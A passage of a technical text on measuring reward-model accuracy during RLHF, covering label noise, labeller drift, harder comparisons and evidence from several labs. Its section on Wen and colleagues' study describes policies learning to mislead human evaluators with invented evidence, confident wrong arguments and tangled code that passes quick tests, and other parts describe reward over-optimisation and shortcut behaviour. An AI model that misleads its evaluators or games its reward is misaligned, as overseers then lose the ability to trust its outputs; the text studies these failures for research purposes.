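Some pairs may have no right answer, although this section has so far assumed that each one does. Zhang and colleagues examined a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and which is better may depend only on whether the reader likes detail.

One study examined two data sets with several labels per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, sometimes finding more than one for a pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first data set and 44% in the second. Ambiguous requests played a part in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses, which one labeller might miss or weigh differently from another,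 in 14% and 24%.

Agreement rates can't distinguish differences in taste from labelling mistakes. If 84% of people prefer one response in every pair and 16% sincerely prefer the other, two people chosen at random agree 73% of the time, the same rate as if they shared one taste and each made mistakes 16% of the time. If the disagreement comes from taste, the "corrected" 79.5% would be how often the reward model matches the majority preference, and the raw 70% would be how often it predicts a random person's choice. Both numbers are useful, but neither would measure accuracy against a true label obscured by noise, and publishing only the corrected one is misleading.

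How much disagreement comes from taste rather than error depends on the task. In the summarisation study, agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons with one another. They were judging summaries against a shared definition of quality, so many of their disagreements may have been oversights, although some of the rise may reflect people deferring to colleagues. Open-ended chat has no such definition, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes that some preferences are ill-defined even when labellers follow a structured protocol. Having the same person judge a pair again some weeks later would help separate taste from error, since a slip should be much less likely to recur than a taste.

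A reward model's scores do not reliably identify the pairs people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all labels. Both kinds favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, so finding the disputed pairs requires several human labels per pair.

The treatment of ties also affects measured accuracy. For agreement between annotators, *How Far Can Camels Go?* gives half a point when exactly one of the two calls a tie. Applied to a reward model that never ties, the same rule gives half a point for every pair that the labeller calls a tie. Suppose the reward model matches the labeller's preference on 70% of the pairs that aren't ties, and ties rise from 10% to 30% of all pairs between two rounds. Accuracy falls from 68% to 64% with half credit, but stays at 70% if ties are excluded. *Learning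 to summarize from human feedback* excludes ties when it calculates agreement, using only comparisons in which both people expressed a preference. Developers can use either rule if they apply it in every round and to the agreement rate as well.

### When the labellers change

A reward model learns the habits of the people whose labels it was trained on. To measure this effect, OpenAI's researchers split the InstructGPT labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers from the training groups and 69.6% on the unseen group. Replacing the labellers between two rounds could therefore lower measured accuracy by about three percentage points even if the policy and the reward model stayed the same.

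Anthropic's pool of labellers changed during the project. Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, and they warn that this complicates the evaluation of their weekly retraining. At one stage about 20 people produced 80% of the data, so a few departures could have affected the labels. Labellers who stay may also change their standards. When later comparisons showed smaller differences between models than earlier work had, one explanation the team offered was that workers had grown used to better models and expected more.

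The summarisation team called this problem "labeler drift" and tried to detect it. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, and the team tracked how often labellers preferred each kind. The rate stayed roughly constant, but a rate near 50% can stay the same even if labellers become much more careless.

A stricter check is to mix a fixed set of old pairs into every round and have them labelled by people who haven't seen them before. The reward model's scores on these pairs never change, so any change in accuracy beyond chance must come from the labellers. If accuracy falls from 72% to 69% on the old pairs and from 72% to 63% on fresh ones, changes in the labellers may explain about three of the nine points. This check can't detect changes in how well people judge behaviour that only the new policy exhibits, which is where misleading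 answers are most likely to appear.

### When people and the reward model make the same mistakes

The noise correction requires that a labeller's mistakes be unrelated to the reward model's. There is good reason to doubt this, since the reward model learned from the choices of similar people. Let $c$ be the covariance between "the label is wrong" and "the reward model is wrong", which is positive when the two tend to go wrong on the same pairs. Then

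$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e + 2c.$$

Suppose the policy learns to cite impressive sources that don't exist. In some pairs, only the worse answer has an invented citation, and both the labeller and the reward model prefer that answer because of it. On all other pairs the labels are correct, and the reward model agrees with 70% of them. If invented citations decide 10% of pairs, measured accuracy is 73% and true accuracy is 63%. If they decide 40%, measured accuracy rises to 82% and true accuracy falls to 42%. Labellers would agree with one another on every pair, so the noise correction would leave measured accuracy unchanged.

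Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with a single click. The team doesn't say how often this happened or test whether the preference model shared the weakness. But the model was trained to predict these choices, so it would be surprising if it hadn't learned some of the same preference. In its three most confident mistakes on a separate evaluation, the model favoured a thorough-sounding but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance.

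### Do people become worse judges after RLHF?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real evaluators on two tasks with known answers. The policy either answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, or wrote programs. For the questions, the team trained it against either a task-specific reward model or a general one trained on preferences from a public chatbot site. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for a hurried human check.

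Thirty-five people hired online evaluated the answers to questions, and 10 students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
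|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose after training, but correctness barely did. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. It also wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). A policy trained on the true answers misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

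With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. That makes $1-2e$ negative, so the noise correction would make a good reward model look bad. But the experiment doesn't provide an on-policy accuracy figure, because people judged single outputs rather than pairs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since reported serious problems with the training set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reply posted in December 2025. They report that the reward models never saw the passage that each question was about, and that the policy saw passages so heavily truncated that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, the policy could learn only to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

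Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of it gaming the reward. When they kept the newer model but restored the truncation, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen's team replied that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators can't check everything. Chandna's team answers that Wen's paper never mentioned this intention. Chandna's team didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming policy.

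I'd separate two claims here, as the critics partly do: that people can be fooled, and that ordinary RLHF teaches policies to fool them.

The human results still show that a policy can learn to get wrong answers approved by people who have the passage and three minutes to read it. The results are much weaker evidence that this happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need.

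### More time, reference answers and expert audits

More time would probably help people who have three minutes to check a long passage. The answer key for those questions came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so careful readers can evidently do better. But Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits, and more time won't help a labeller who has no way to check a claim.

Labellers can check responses against a reference answer or a list of points to look for. This suits questions with known answers, but on open-ended prompts it may lead labellers to mark down a good response that takes a different approach. The source of the reference also matters, because if a language model wrote it and the reward model learned from similar machine judgements, the reference could bring back the shared errors it was meant to remove. A language model wrote some of the lists of key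 features that *RMB*'s annotators worked from.

Both remedies change what a label means, so accuracy figures from the new procedure aren't comparable with those from earlier rounds. Developers can measure the difference by labelling one round's pairs both ways. If the reward model's accuracy is 75% against quick labels and 66% against slow ones, the difference at that checkpoint is nine points. Subtracting nine points from every other round would be unsafe, because the difference would grow if the policy were getting better at misleading hurried labellers.

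An expert audit doesn't change the main series. Ordinary labellers still judge every pair, and experts with ample time and access to sources judge a random subsample without seeing the labels or the scores. Suppose the reward model agrees with ordinary labels on 75% of 1,000 pairs, and experts audit 150 of those pairs. On the audited pairs, the reward model agrees with the ordinary label 112 times. The experts overturn 39 labels, 29 where the reward model had agreed with the labeller and 10 where it had disagreed. The reward model therefore agrees with the experts on 93 pairs, 19 fewer, which is a drop of 12.7 points. Subtracting that from 75% gives an adjusted accuracy for the round of about 62%, give or take eight points.

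The audit has to include pairs on which the labeller and the reward model agree. Developers may want to send experts only the disagreements, where there is clearly an error. In this example, experts would then find the 10 wrong labels that had counted against the reward model but none of the 29 shared mistakes, so the adjustment would raise measured accuracy.

Expert labels are imperfect too. In the summarisation study, the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of ordinary comparisons, no more often than labellers agreed with them. Experts may also value different things from the people who will use the model, in which case part of the 12.7 points reflects different preferences. Wen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently convincing answer will also fool developers who spot-check outputs.

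## Separating a stale reward model from harder comparisons

On-policy accuracy can fall because the pairs have become harder to compare, even if the labels are sound and the reward model is no worse. As training removes a policy's worst responses, the remaining ones tend to be more similar in quality, and people's choices between them get closer to chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with exactly the right scores matches people's choices on 73% of pairs that differ in quality by 1, but on only 62% of pairs that differ by 0.5.

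Developers need to know whether the reward model is stale, meaning it no longer fits the policy's outputs, or the comparisons have become harder before they decide what to do. Training on fresh labels can fix a stale reward model, but it can't make two equally good answers easier to rank.

### Signs of harder pairs at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues' final preference model matched the label on 74% of pairs from their starting model, 70% of pairs from the system that showed the best of several samples, and 67% of "online" pairs, which came from policies trained with RLHF. The preference model was trained on all three kinds of data, so none of these outputs was of a new kind. The team concludes that better responses are harder to tell apart.

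A shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop from 74% to 70%. The best-of-several set had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons, more than the 44,000 from the starting model, and the responses in both sets came from the same underlying language model. The cause of the further drop to 67% is less clear. The online set was the smallest, with 22,000 comparisons, so the preference model had the fewest examples of the outputs it judged least accurately. The prompts and labellers may also have differed between the sets.

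Accuracy also fell as the team raised the threshold that both responses' scores had to exceed. They name three causes: telling sophisticated responses apart may take a more capable model, the training data contains few very good responses, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. Fresh labels could fix the shortage of good examples, but the similarity in scores comes from the pairs themselves, so this result doesn't separate a stale reward model from harder comparisons either. Choosing pairs by score may also lower accuracy, since it tends to pick out responses that the preference model over-scores.

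Meta's labellers recorded how close each pair was by grading their preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. *Llama 2* reports that the share of near-ties rose sharply over 14 weekly batches while the share of clear preferences fell. It attributes this to improving models, which left labellers choosing between two equally good responses. Meta was also deliberately making the prompts harder, and reward scores on each new batch's prompts fell steadily, so the pairs changed in at least two ways at once.

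Reward models are much more accurate on pairs where annotators strongly prefer one response. On Meta's helpfulness test set, which contains 1,000 examples held out from each batch, the helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of the clearest pairs and 54.7% of the closest. The safety reward model's accuracy on safety pairs varied even more, from 94.3% on the clearest to 55.3% on the closest.

### A fall in accuracy without any decay

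Suppose the mix of pairs changes during a training run, but the helpfulness model's accuracy at each preference strength stays the same. The accuracies in this table are Meta's, but both mixes are invented.

| Labeller's preference | Accuracy | Share of pairs, first round | Share of pairs, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 40% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 30% |
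| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 10% | 40% |
| **Accuracy over all pairs** | | **70.2%** | **61.7%** |

Accuracy falls by 8.5 points even though the reward model ranks every kind of pair just as well as before. The drop in the earlier example, from 72% to 63%, was only slightly larger, and a developer might easily have taken it for decay in the reward model.

### Comparing pairs of the same preference strength

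The simplest remedy is to hold the mix of preference strengths constant across rounds. In every labelling round, labellers grade the strength of their preference on the same scale. Developers then compute accuracy separately at each strength and average the results, weighting each strength by its share of the first round's comparisons. In the table, this changes the last round's accuracy from 61.7% back to 70.2%, which is correct because accuracy did not decay at any strength.

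Suppose the reward model has also become worse, and its accuracies in the last round are 74%, 63%, 58% and 53%. The raw figure for that round is 58.6%, a fall of 11.6 points. Weighted by the first round's shares, it is 65.4%, a fall of 4.8 points. The changing mix accounts for the other 6.8 points.

Accuracy on the clearest pairs deserves the most attention. *Llama 2* argues that it matters most for improving the policy. People also agree more often on those pairs, so a drop in accuracy is less likely to come from noisy labels. But clear preferences become rare as the policy improves. If a round of 200 pairs had the same mix as the last round, only 20 would be clear, and an accuracy of 80.7% on 20 pairs has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

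The check fails if labellers change what they mean by "significantly better". If they become more generous, so that a quarter of the pairs they now put in that group would once have counted as "better", accuracy in the group falls from 80.7% to 77.4% without any decay. Labellers who have grown used to good responses could shift the scale in either direction.

A further weakness is that the same person supplies both the preference and its strength. A labeller who falls for an invented citation may well mark the worse answer as significantly better, and the pair then counts as a clear one. Having a second labeller grade the strength without seeing the first label would make this kind of error less likely. Even then, strength reflects how different two responses look to a person. Two long proofs may look clearly different to a mathematician who spots the error in one, but still be very hard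 for any reward model to rank.

### Comparing the reward model with a second person

Agreement between people measures how difficult the pairs are without relying on anyone's grading scale. A second person labels each pair in the round without seeing the first label. Developers then count how often the second person and the reward model each agree with the first label on the same pairs. If the pairs have become harder, both rates should fall.

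Agreement between labellers can help explain the reward model's fall in accuracy from 72% to 63%. If agreement also fell, from 73% of pairs in the first round to 64% in the last, the reward model is still about as good as an extra labeller, and harder pairs are a plausible explanation. If agreement stayed at 73%, the pairs are no harder for people, and the reward model's decay is the more likely cause.

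Even in the first case, estimated true accuracy would fall from 82% to 75% after the noise correction described earlier. This is consistent with the comparison, because the correction only removes the effect of labelling errors, and true accuracy also falls when pairs are so close that a good judge makes mistakes.

Bai and colleagues made this kind of comparison on about 320 pairs from their earlier data. The preference model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so by this measure it was as good as a person on those pairs. The same comparison on online pairs would help show whether 67% was a poor result or about the best anyone could do.

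Comparisons that are hard for people may not be hard for a reward model. If the policy starts to write long technical answers, labellers may disagree more because they lack the expertise to judge them. If the reward model became stale at the same time, its lower accuracy would be wrongly attributed to harder comparisons. The reward model's mistakes can also go unnoticed when labellers share them, as with the invented citations, because both agreement rates stay high. Both rounds of labelling also need the same pool of labellers.

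### Comparing accuracy with what the score gaps imply

The reward model's scores also contain a prediction of its accuracy. Each score gap implies a probability that people will choose the higher-scoring response. Averaging these probabilities over the $n$ labelled pairs gives the implied accuracy:

$$A_{\text{implied}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(|r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_i')|\big).$$

If the policy's responses have become closer in quality and the reward model still fits them, the gaps between their reward scores shrink, and the accuracy implied by those gaps falls along with observed accuracy. If observed accuracy falls but the gaps stay wide, the reward model has become overconfident.

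Suppose observed and implied accuracy are both 72% in the first round, and observed accuracy is 63% in the last. If implied accuracy in the last round were 64%, that would suggest the pairs had become harder. If it were still 72%, harder pairs would not explain the nine-point drop, and decay in the reward model would be a plausible cause.

This checks calibration, and it works best when done separately for each group of similar score gaps, because overconfidence on wide gaps can cancel underconfidence on narrow ones. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against score gap alongside the curve $\sigma(\text{gap})$. On held-out data similar to the training data, preference models trained only on helpfulness followed the curve closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Calibration worsened at higher scores, which the team attributed to a lack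 of data there. They trust these probabilities only for familiar kinds of output and within the range of scores tested.

The score gaps must come from the pairs people labelled. When the team predicted win rates from scores on held-out prompts, the predictions disagreed with people partly because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from those prompts. Predictions also don't add up reliably across models. If one model beats a second by a gap of 2, and the second beats a third by 2, the true gap between the first and third may be less than 4.

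LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested calibration on unfamiliar text. They compared an open reward model's performance on English summaries with its performance on the same summaries translated into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% on the translations. To measure calibration error, they sorted pairs into ten bins by implied probability and averaged the absolute difference between implied and observed accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each. This error rose from 14.5% to 20.0%, so a calibration check would have detected the change. Developers need a baseline for this check because the error was already large on the original English summaries.

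The check can miss a severe failure. LeVine and colleagues also damaged the summaries by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. With light damage, accuracy dropped faster than the reward model's confidence. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became even better than on intact text, although accuracy was much lower. A developer who saw these results would conclude that the pairs were harder, when the reward model was actually scoring text unlike its training data. The team cautions that the original preferences may not hold for heavily scrambled summaries and that random word changes don't resemble any real shift. The experiment still shows that good calibration doesn't rule out decay in the reward model.

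The same study also tests a warning sign that requires no labels. It combines the reward model's scores for a pair of responses into $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, which is lower when the scores are higher, and treats low values as a sign of familiar text. When only the responses were translated, this measure ranked a translated pair as less familiar than an English one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it would be misleading during RLHF, because training raises the scores and would therefore make the policy's outputs look more familiar no matter how strange they became.

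Noisier labels can also create a gap between implied and observed accuracy when the reward model hasn't decayed. They lower observed accuracy, as described earlier, but don't change the reward model's scores.

The training loss can also inflate the gaps. Meta's developers subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the ranking loss, with larger margins for stronger preferences, to push the scores of clearly different responses further apart. If people split 73 to 27 on a pair, the ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 1. If every label on such pairs carries a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.65, which would imply a split of 84 to 16. *Llama 2* reports that the margin pushed scores towards extremes, and suggests more work on calibration for that reason. Developers who use a margin can use the first round's labels to refit the curve that turns gaps into probabilities, then keep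 that curve fixed in later rounds.

### Scoring the same pairs with an old and a new reward model

The strongest check is to vary the reward model while holding the pairs and labels fixed. It goes as follows.

1. Keep the original reward model.
2. After a labelling round, train a new version on data that includes some of the fresh labels, and keep the other labelled pairs for testing.
3. Score the test pairs from that round with both versions.
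4. Score the test pairs from every earlier round with both versions too.

Rescoring old pairs requires no new labels. The results fit in a table with a row for each reward-model version and a column for each round. The figures here are invented.

| Reward model | Start of training | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| Original data plus labels from the middle round | 73% | 71% | 66% |
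| Original data plus labels from the middle and end rounds | 73% | 71% | 69% |
| Original data plus as many extra labels on starting-model outputs | 73% | 69% | 64% |

Each row follows one reward model as the pairs change, so a drop in accuracy could come from harder pairs, a stale reward model, or both. Difficulty can't explain differences within a column, because every version is tested on the same pairs and labels. At the end of training, the newest version is right on 69% of pairs and the original on 63%.

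Not all of those six points need be decay, because the newest version is also one point better on pairs from the start. Let $r_0$ be the original reward model, $r_t$ the newest, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\pi_t$ the current one. An estimate that allows for this general improvement is

$$\big[A(r_0,\pi_0)-A(r_0,\pi_t)\big]-\big[A(r_t,\pi_0)-A(r_t,\pi_t)\big] = (72-63)-(73-69) = 5 \text{ points}.$$

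The original reward model lost nine points of accuracy over the run, and the newest lost four on the same pairs. On this reading, decay explains five of the nine points. The other four come from something that fresh labels didn't fix, probably harder pairs or noisier labels. Ackermann and colleagues make the same comparison, using losses instead of accuracies, to bound how much worse the old model is on the current policy's outputs.

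Anthropic's 74%, 70% and 67% fill only the newest version's row in such a table. They show how accuracy varies across the three kinds of pair for a model trained on all three. Filling in the missing row would require testing a preference model trained only on the earliest data on the same online pairs. A score of 66% would mean almost no decay, while 58% would mean a good deal.

This check is usually flawed because the new version has more training data as well as newer data. Bai and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to their helpfulness results. If the logarithm is natural, each doubling of the data adds about one point of accuracy, so a new version trained on twice as many labels might slightly beat the old one on any set of pairs. The last row of the table controls for this with a reward model that gets the same number of extra labels, but on old outputs. It reaches only 64% at the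 end, and the remaining five points come from labelling newer outputs.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) includes a similar control, comparing a reward model updated during reinforcement learning with one that is never updated and another that gets further training on static preference data. Bai's team held the amount of data fixed instead. They trained one preference model on about 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on about 15,000 from each of their three sources, then trained a policy against each. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data model, which shows that the mixed data was more useful for its size. However, the team compared the policies, not the preference models' accuracy on the same pairs.

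Refitting the reward model to the original labels removes the difference in data. In the toy problem from Ackermann's team, a network became accurate on the current policy's outputs again when it was refitted to the same labels, weighted towards those outputs. Adding a row for this kind of refit to the table would show how much accuracy developers could recover without new labels.

The subtraction in the formula assumes that extra data helps equally on old and new pairs. It can also overstate decay if the new version does worse than the old one on old pairs. Suppose the new version scored 70% on pairs from the start and 69% on pairs from the end. The formula would then give eight points of decay, although the two versions differ by only six points on the current policy's pairs. Developers should therefore report that difference as well.

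Too few fresh labels cause the opposite error. A new version trained on little data from the current policy may fit that policy's outputs poorly, and decay will then look like difficulty in the table. A small test set also makes the comparison imprecise. If the two versions disagree on 48 of 200 test pairs, and the new one is right on 30 of those, its six-point lead has a margin of error of about seven points.

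New labellers can also make the old reward model look stale, as the three-point drop in accuracy on unseen InstructGPT labellers suggests. If the labellers change between the first and last rounds, a new version trained on the new group's labels will predict their preferences better than the old version does on the same pairs. To test for this, developers can have the new labellers judge some of the old pairs. If the new version also leads by three points on these labels, but not on the original labels for the same pairs, it has probably learned the new group's preferences.

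## What measurements with human labels have found

Most studies that tested a reward model against human labels compared two finished policies, or compared the reward model's predicted win rate with the human one, rather than measuring on-policy accuracy. Such results can show that a reward model makes errors, but not how often it misranks pairs of the current policy's outputs.

### Training without fresh labels

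Evidence that preference labels go out of date predates RLHF on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A labeller compared one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a reward predictor learned from the comparisons while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. The team normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one experiment they collected them all at the beginning.

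The agents did poorly. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

This experiment used simulated labels from a program that chose whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. The program supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The experiment measured the agent's true reward, so it doesn't show how often the predictor ranked clips correctly. Elsewhere in the paper, human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or somewhat worse, so there is little reason to think they would have helped the predictor here. But the problem may be worse for games than for language. An untrained agent plays at random, so its early clips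 show little of what it will do later, whereas a language model can already write fluent answers when RLHF begins.

Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison two years later, with human labels and a language model. In the online version, they kept collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. In the offline version, every label came from the starting model's outputs. Both versions of the summarisation experiment used 60,000 labels. They then had each final policy summarise the same 1,024 texts and asked three people to choose between the summaries.

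The majority preferred the online policy's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts and doesn't explain the difference.) Fresh labels made almost no difference on two style tasks, continuing a story cheerfully or with vivid description. With 5,000 labels each, the online policy won 50% of comparisons on the first task and 52% on the second. The team suggests that style tasks need very little data because pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a few labels. Fresh labels would then have few reward-model errors to correct.

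With 1,024 texts, the margin of error on 64% is about three points either way, so the choice of texts can't explain the result, but differences between training runs might. On the same Reddit data, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, probably because of such differences rather than because more labels do harm. The team notes that results vary considerably between runs and that repeating runs with human labellers is expensive.

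Another problem is that labellers may have rewarded copying. The online policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The team suspects that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and admits that continuous collection made such habits harder to catch. The reward model may therefore have learned this shortcut more thoroughly from fresh labels. Labellers from the same company also judged the final policies, so the 64% doesn't show whether the summaries were better or only fit the shortcut better.

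### Optimising harder against one reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a series of policies against the same early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written references to measure its actual win rate, and the reward model's scores were used to calculate a predicted win rate.

Under light optimisation, people liked the summaries more. As the penalty for diverging from the supervised model weakened and the policies moved further from it, the actual win rate fell below the reward model's prediction. By the end, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Because the reward model never changed, the growing error must have come from what the policies had learned to write.

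This is good evidence of over-optimisation, but it doesn't show developers how quickly a reward model's accuracy falls during training. The policies came from separate training runs rather than checkpoints of a single run, and the team deliberately over-optimised some of them. Comparing outputs with references also doesn't measure on-policy accuracy, as the flattery example showed.

### Why Anthropic's predicted gains were too large

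Bai and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in 2022, when they had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their final policies from different points in training. They reported the results as Elo scores, a scale borrowed from chess in which the difference between two scores implies a win rate:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with a score gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

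The team calculated the crowdworkers' Elo scores from chats in which two snapshots each responded at every turn. The worker chose one of the responses, which counted as a win for the snapshot that wrote it. The team then found the Elo scores that made the recorded wins and losses most probable. To predict the same scores without people, they sampled responses from each snapshot to a fixed set of held-out prompts, averaged the preference model's scores and converted the averages to Elo units.

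The crowdworkers' scores showed that the policy improved during training, but significantly less than the preference model predicted. The team considered three possible causes: the held-out prompts might differ from live conversations, the scores might not add up consistently across several models, or the preference model might be wrong about the trained policy's responses. To separate these causes, they calculated Elo scores in four ways.

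| Measurement | Where the responses came from | What determined the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Average preference-model score |
| Average score on crowdworker data | Live conversations | Average preference-model score |
| Ranking on crowdworker data | Live conversations | Which response the preference model scored higher |
| Crowdworker preferences | Live conversations | Which response the worker chose |

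Each row differs from the one above it in one respect, so the change in Elo between rows shows the effect of that difference. Moving from held-out prompts to live conversations removed a significant part of the overestimate. Replacing average scores with a count of which response scored higher made little difference. The rest of the overestimate was the difference between the last two rows, which use the preference model's and the crowdworkers' judgments of the same responses. The paper shows the size of each change only in a graph.

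It mattered who had written the earlier responses in a conversation. On a held-out prompt, other models had written them, and the snapshot wrote only the last response. In a live test, the two snapshots had written them all. One plausible explanation, which the team didn't test, is that a good answer early in a live conversation helps both snapshots afterwards, so the weaker one looks better than it would alone.

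Whatever its cause, this part of the gap is not a decline in the preference model's accuracy. The preference model could have been accurate on both the held-out prompts and the live conversations, with the policy improving less on the live conversations. A developer who compared the reward curve from training with human win rates from live conversations would have wrongly attributed the whole gap to the preference model.

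Crowdworkers' random mistakes also account for part of the remaining gap. Suppose the newer snapshot writes the better response in 80% of pairs, and workers pick the wrong response 20% of the time. They would then choose the newer snapshot in 68% of pairs, a lead of 131 Elo points. A preference model that judged every pair correctly would choose it in 80%, a lead of 241 points, and so would appear to overstate the improvement by 110 points.

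Elo scores also can't be converted into accuracy. If the preference model scores the newer snapshot higher in 75% of pairs and people prefer it in 65%, the two could agree on anywhere from 40% to 90% of the pairs. The team had both sets of choices for the same pairs, so it could have counted the agreements directly. The pairwise figures it published, the 74%, 70% and 67% discussed earlier, come from other test sets.

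### *Llama 2*'s warning about decay

*Llama 2* states that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" if the reward model doesn't see outputs from the newest policy, and gives this as the reason for collecting new preferences with the latest models before each round of tuning. It cites earlier research for the claim about accuracy. It includes no decay curve for a frozen reward model, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy would have fallen at Meta.

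Meta's developers had test examples from every batch of human labels, but they pooled them to test the final reward models. The helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of the helpfulness pairs and the safety model on 64.5% of the safety pairs. Meta's paper also plots how accuracy improved as the training data grew from week to week, but the developers retrained the reward model each time. Testing the first week's reward model on each later batch would have shown how a fixed model's accuracy changed over time.

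The developers did compare the reward models with people in another way. Three annotators rated the quality of individual answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores were well calibrated with their ratings overall. This supports using the score to judge single answers. It is weaker evidence that the score ranks close pairs correctly, because a small error in either score can reverse the ranking.

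Meta also scored the policy with a second, more general reward model, trained on various public preference data, to guard against over-optimisation. It had not seen the two models' scores diverge, and it suggests that regularly updating its own reward model may have helped. Like Anthropic's split-data test, this check uses one reward model to check another, and it needs no new human labels. But agreement between the two is reassuring only if the second is accurate enough to reveal the first one's errors, and *Llama 2* doesn't give the second model's accuracy. Two public reward models that Meta tested were right on only 52.8% and 53.8% of its helpfulness pairs, barely better than chance, and a model that inaccurate could easily miss a problem.

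The paper's comparisons with ChatGPT illustrate how model judges can agree with each other more than with people. Meta's own reward models favoured Llama 2-Chat over ChatGPT by a wide margin. GPT-4, used as a more neutral judge, favoured the latest version by less but still gave it a win rate of more than 60%. In the human evaluation, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of those that weren't ties. The human evaluation used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

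### Human and predicted win rates at Meta

A later Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), reports human win rates, reward-model win rates and reward-model accuracy over many iterations of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes 15 versions of the model. The team started from Llama 3.1 and repeatedly collected new conversations and labels, retrained its reward models and trained a new version of the chat model.

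Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators chatted with each new version and its predecessor side by side. They preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward models predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward models correctly predicted that annotators would prefer each new version, but consistently overestimated the margin.

Anthropic's diagnosis suggests two reasons why reward-model error may not fully explain this result. First, the human comparisons took place in live chats, while the reward models scored responses to a prepared set of prompts. Second, random labelling mistakes would pull the human win rate towards 50%. At an error rate of 20%, a true win rate of 57.6% would appear as 54.6%. The team did remove one possible distortion by having the software continue the conversation after each turn with one of the two responses at random, rather than the one the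 annotator preferred.

As part of the launch, the team also ran week-long tests that gave a random group of users the new version and compared their usage with that of a group on the current one. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the product, and "depth" measured how much people used it, counting only those who used it at all. These tests record users' behaviour rather than their judgements about which response is better.

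Version 12 was the clearest failure. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred it to the previous version 70.7% of the time. Successful versions typically scored between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, version 12 scored only 43.7%. When real users got it, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had over-optimised the reward model, and they now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

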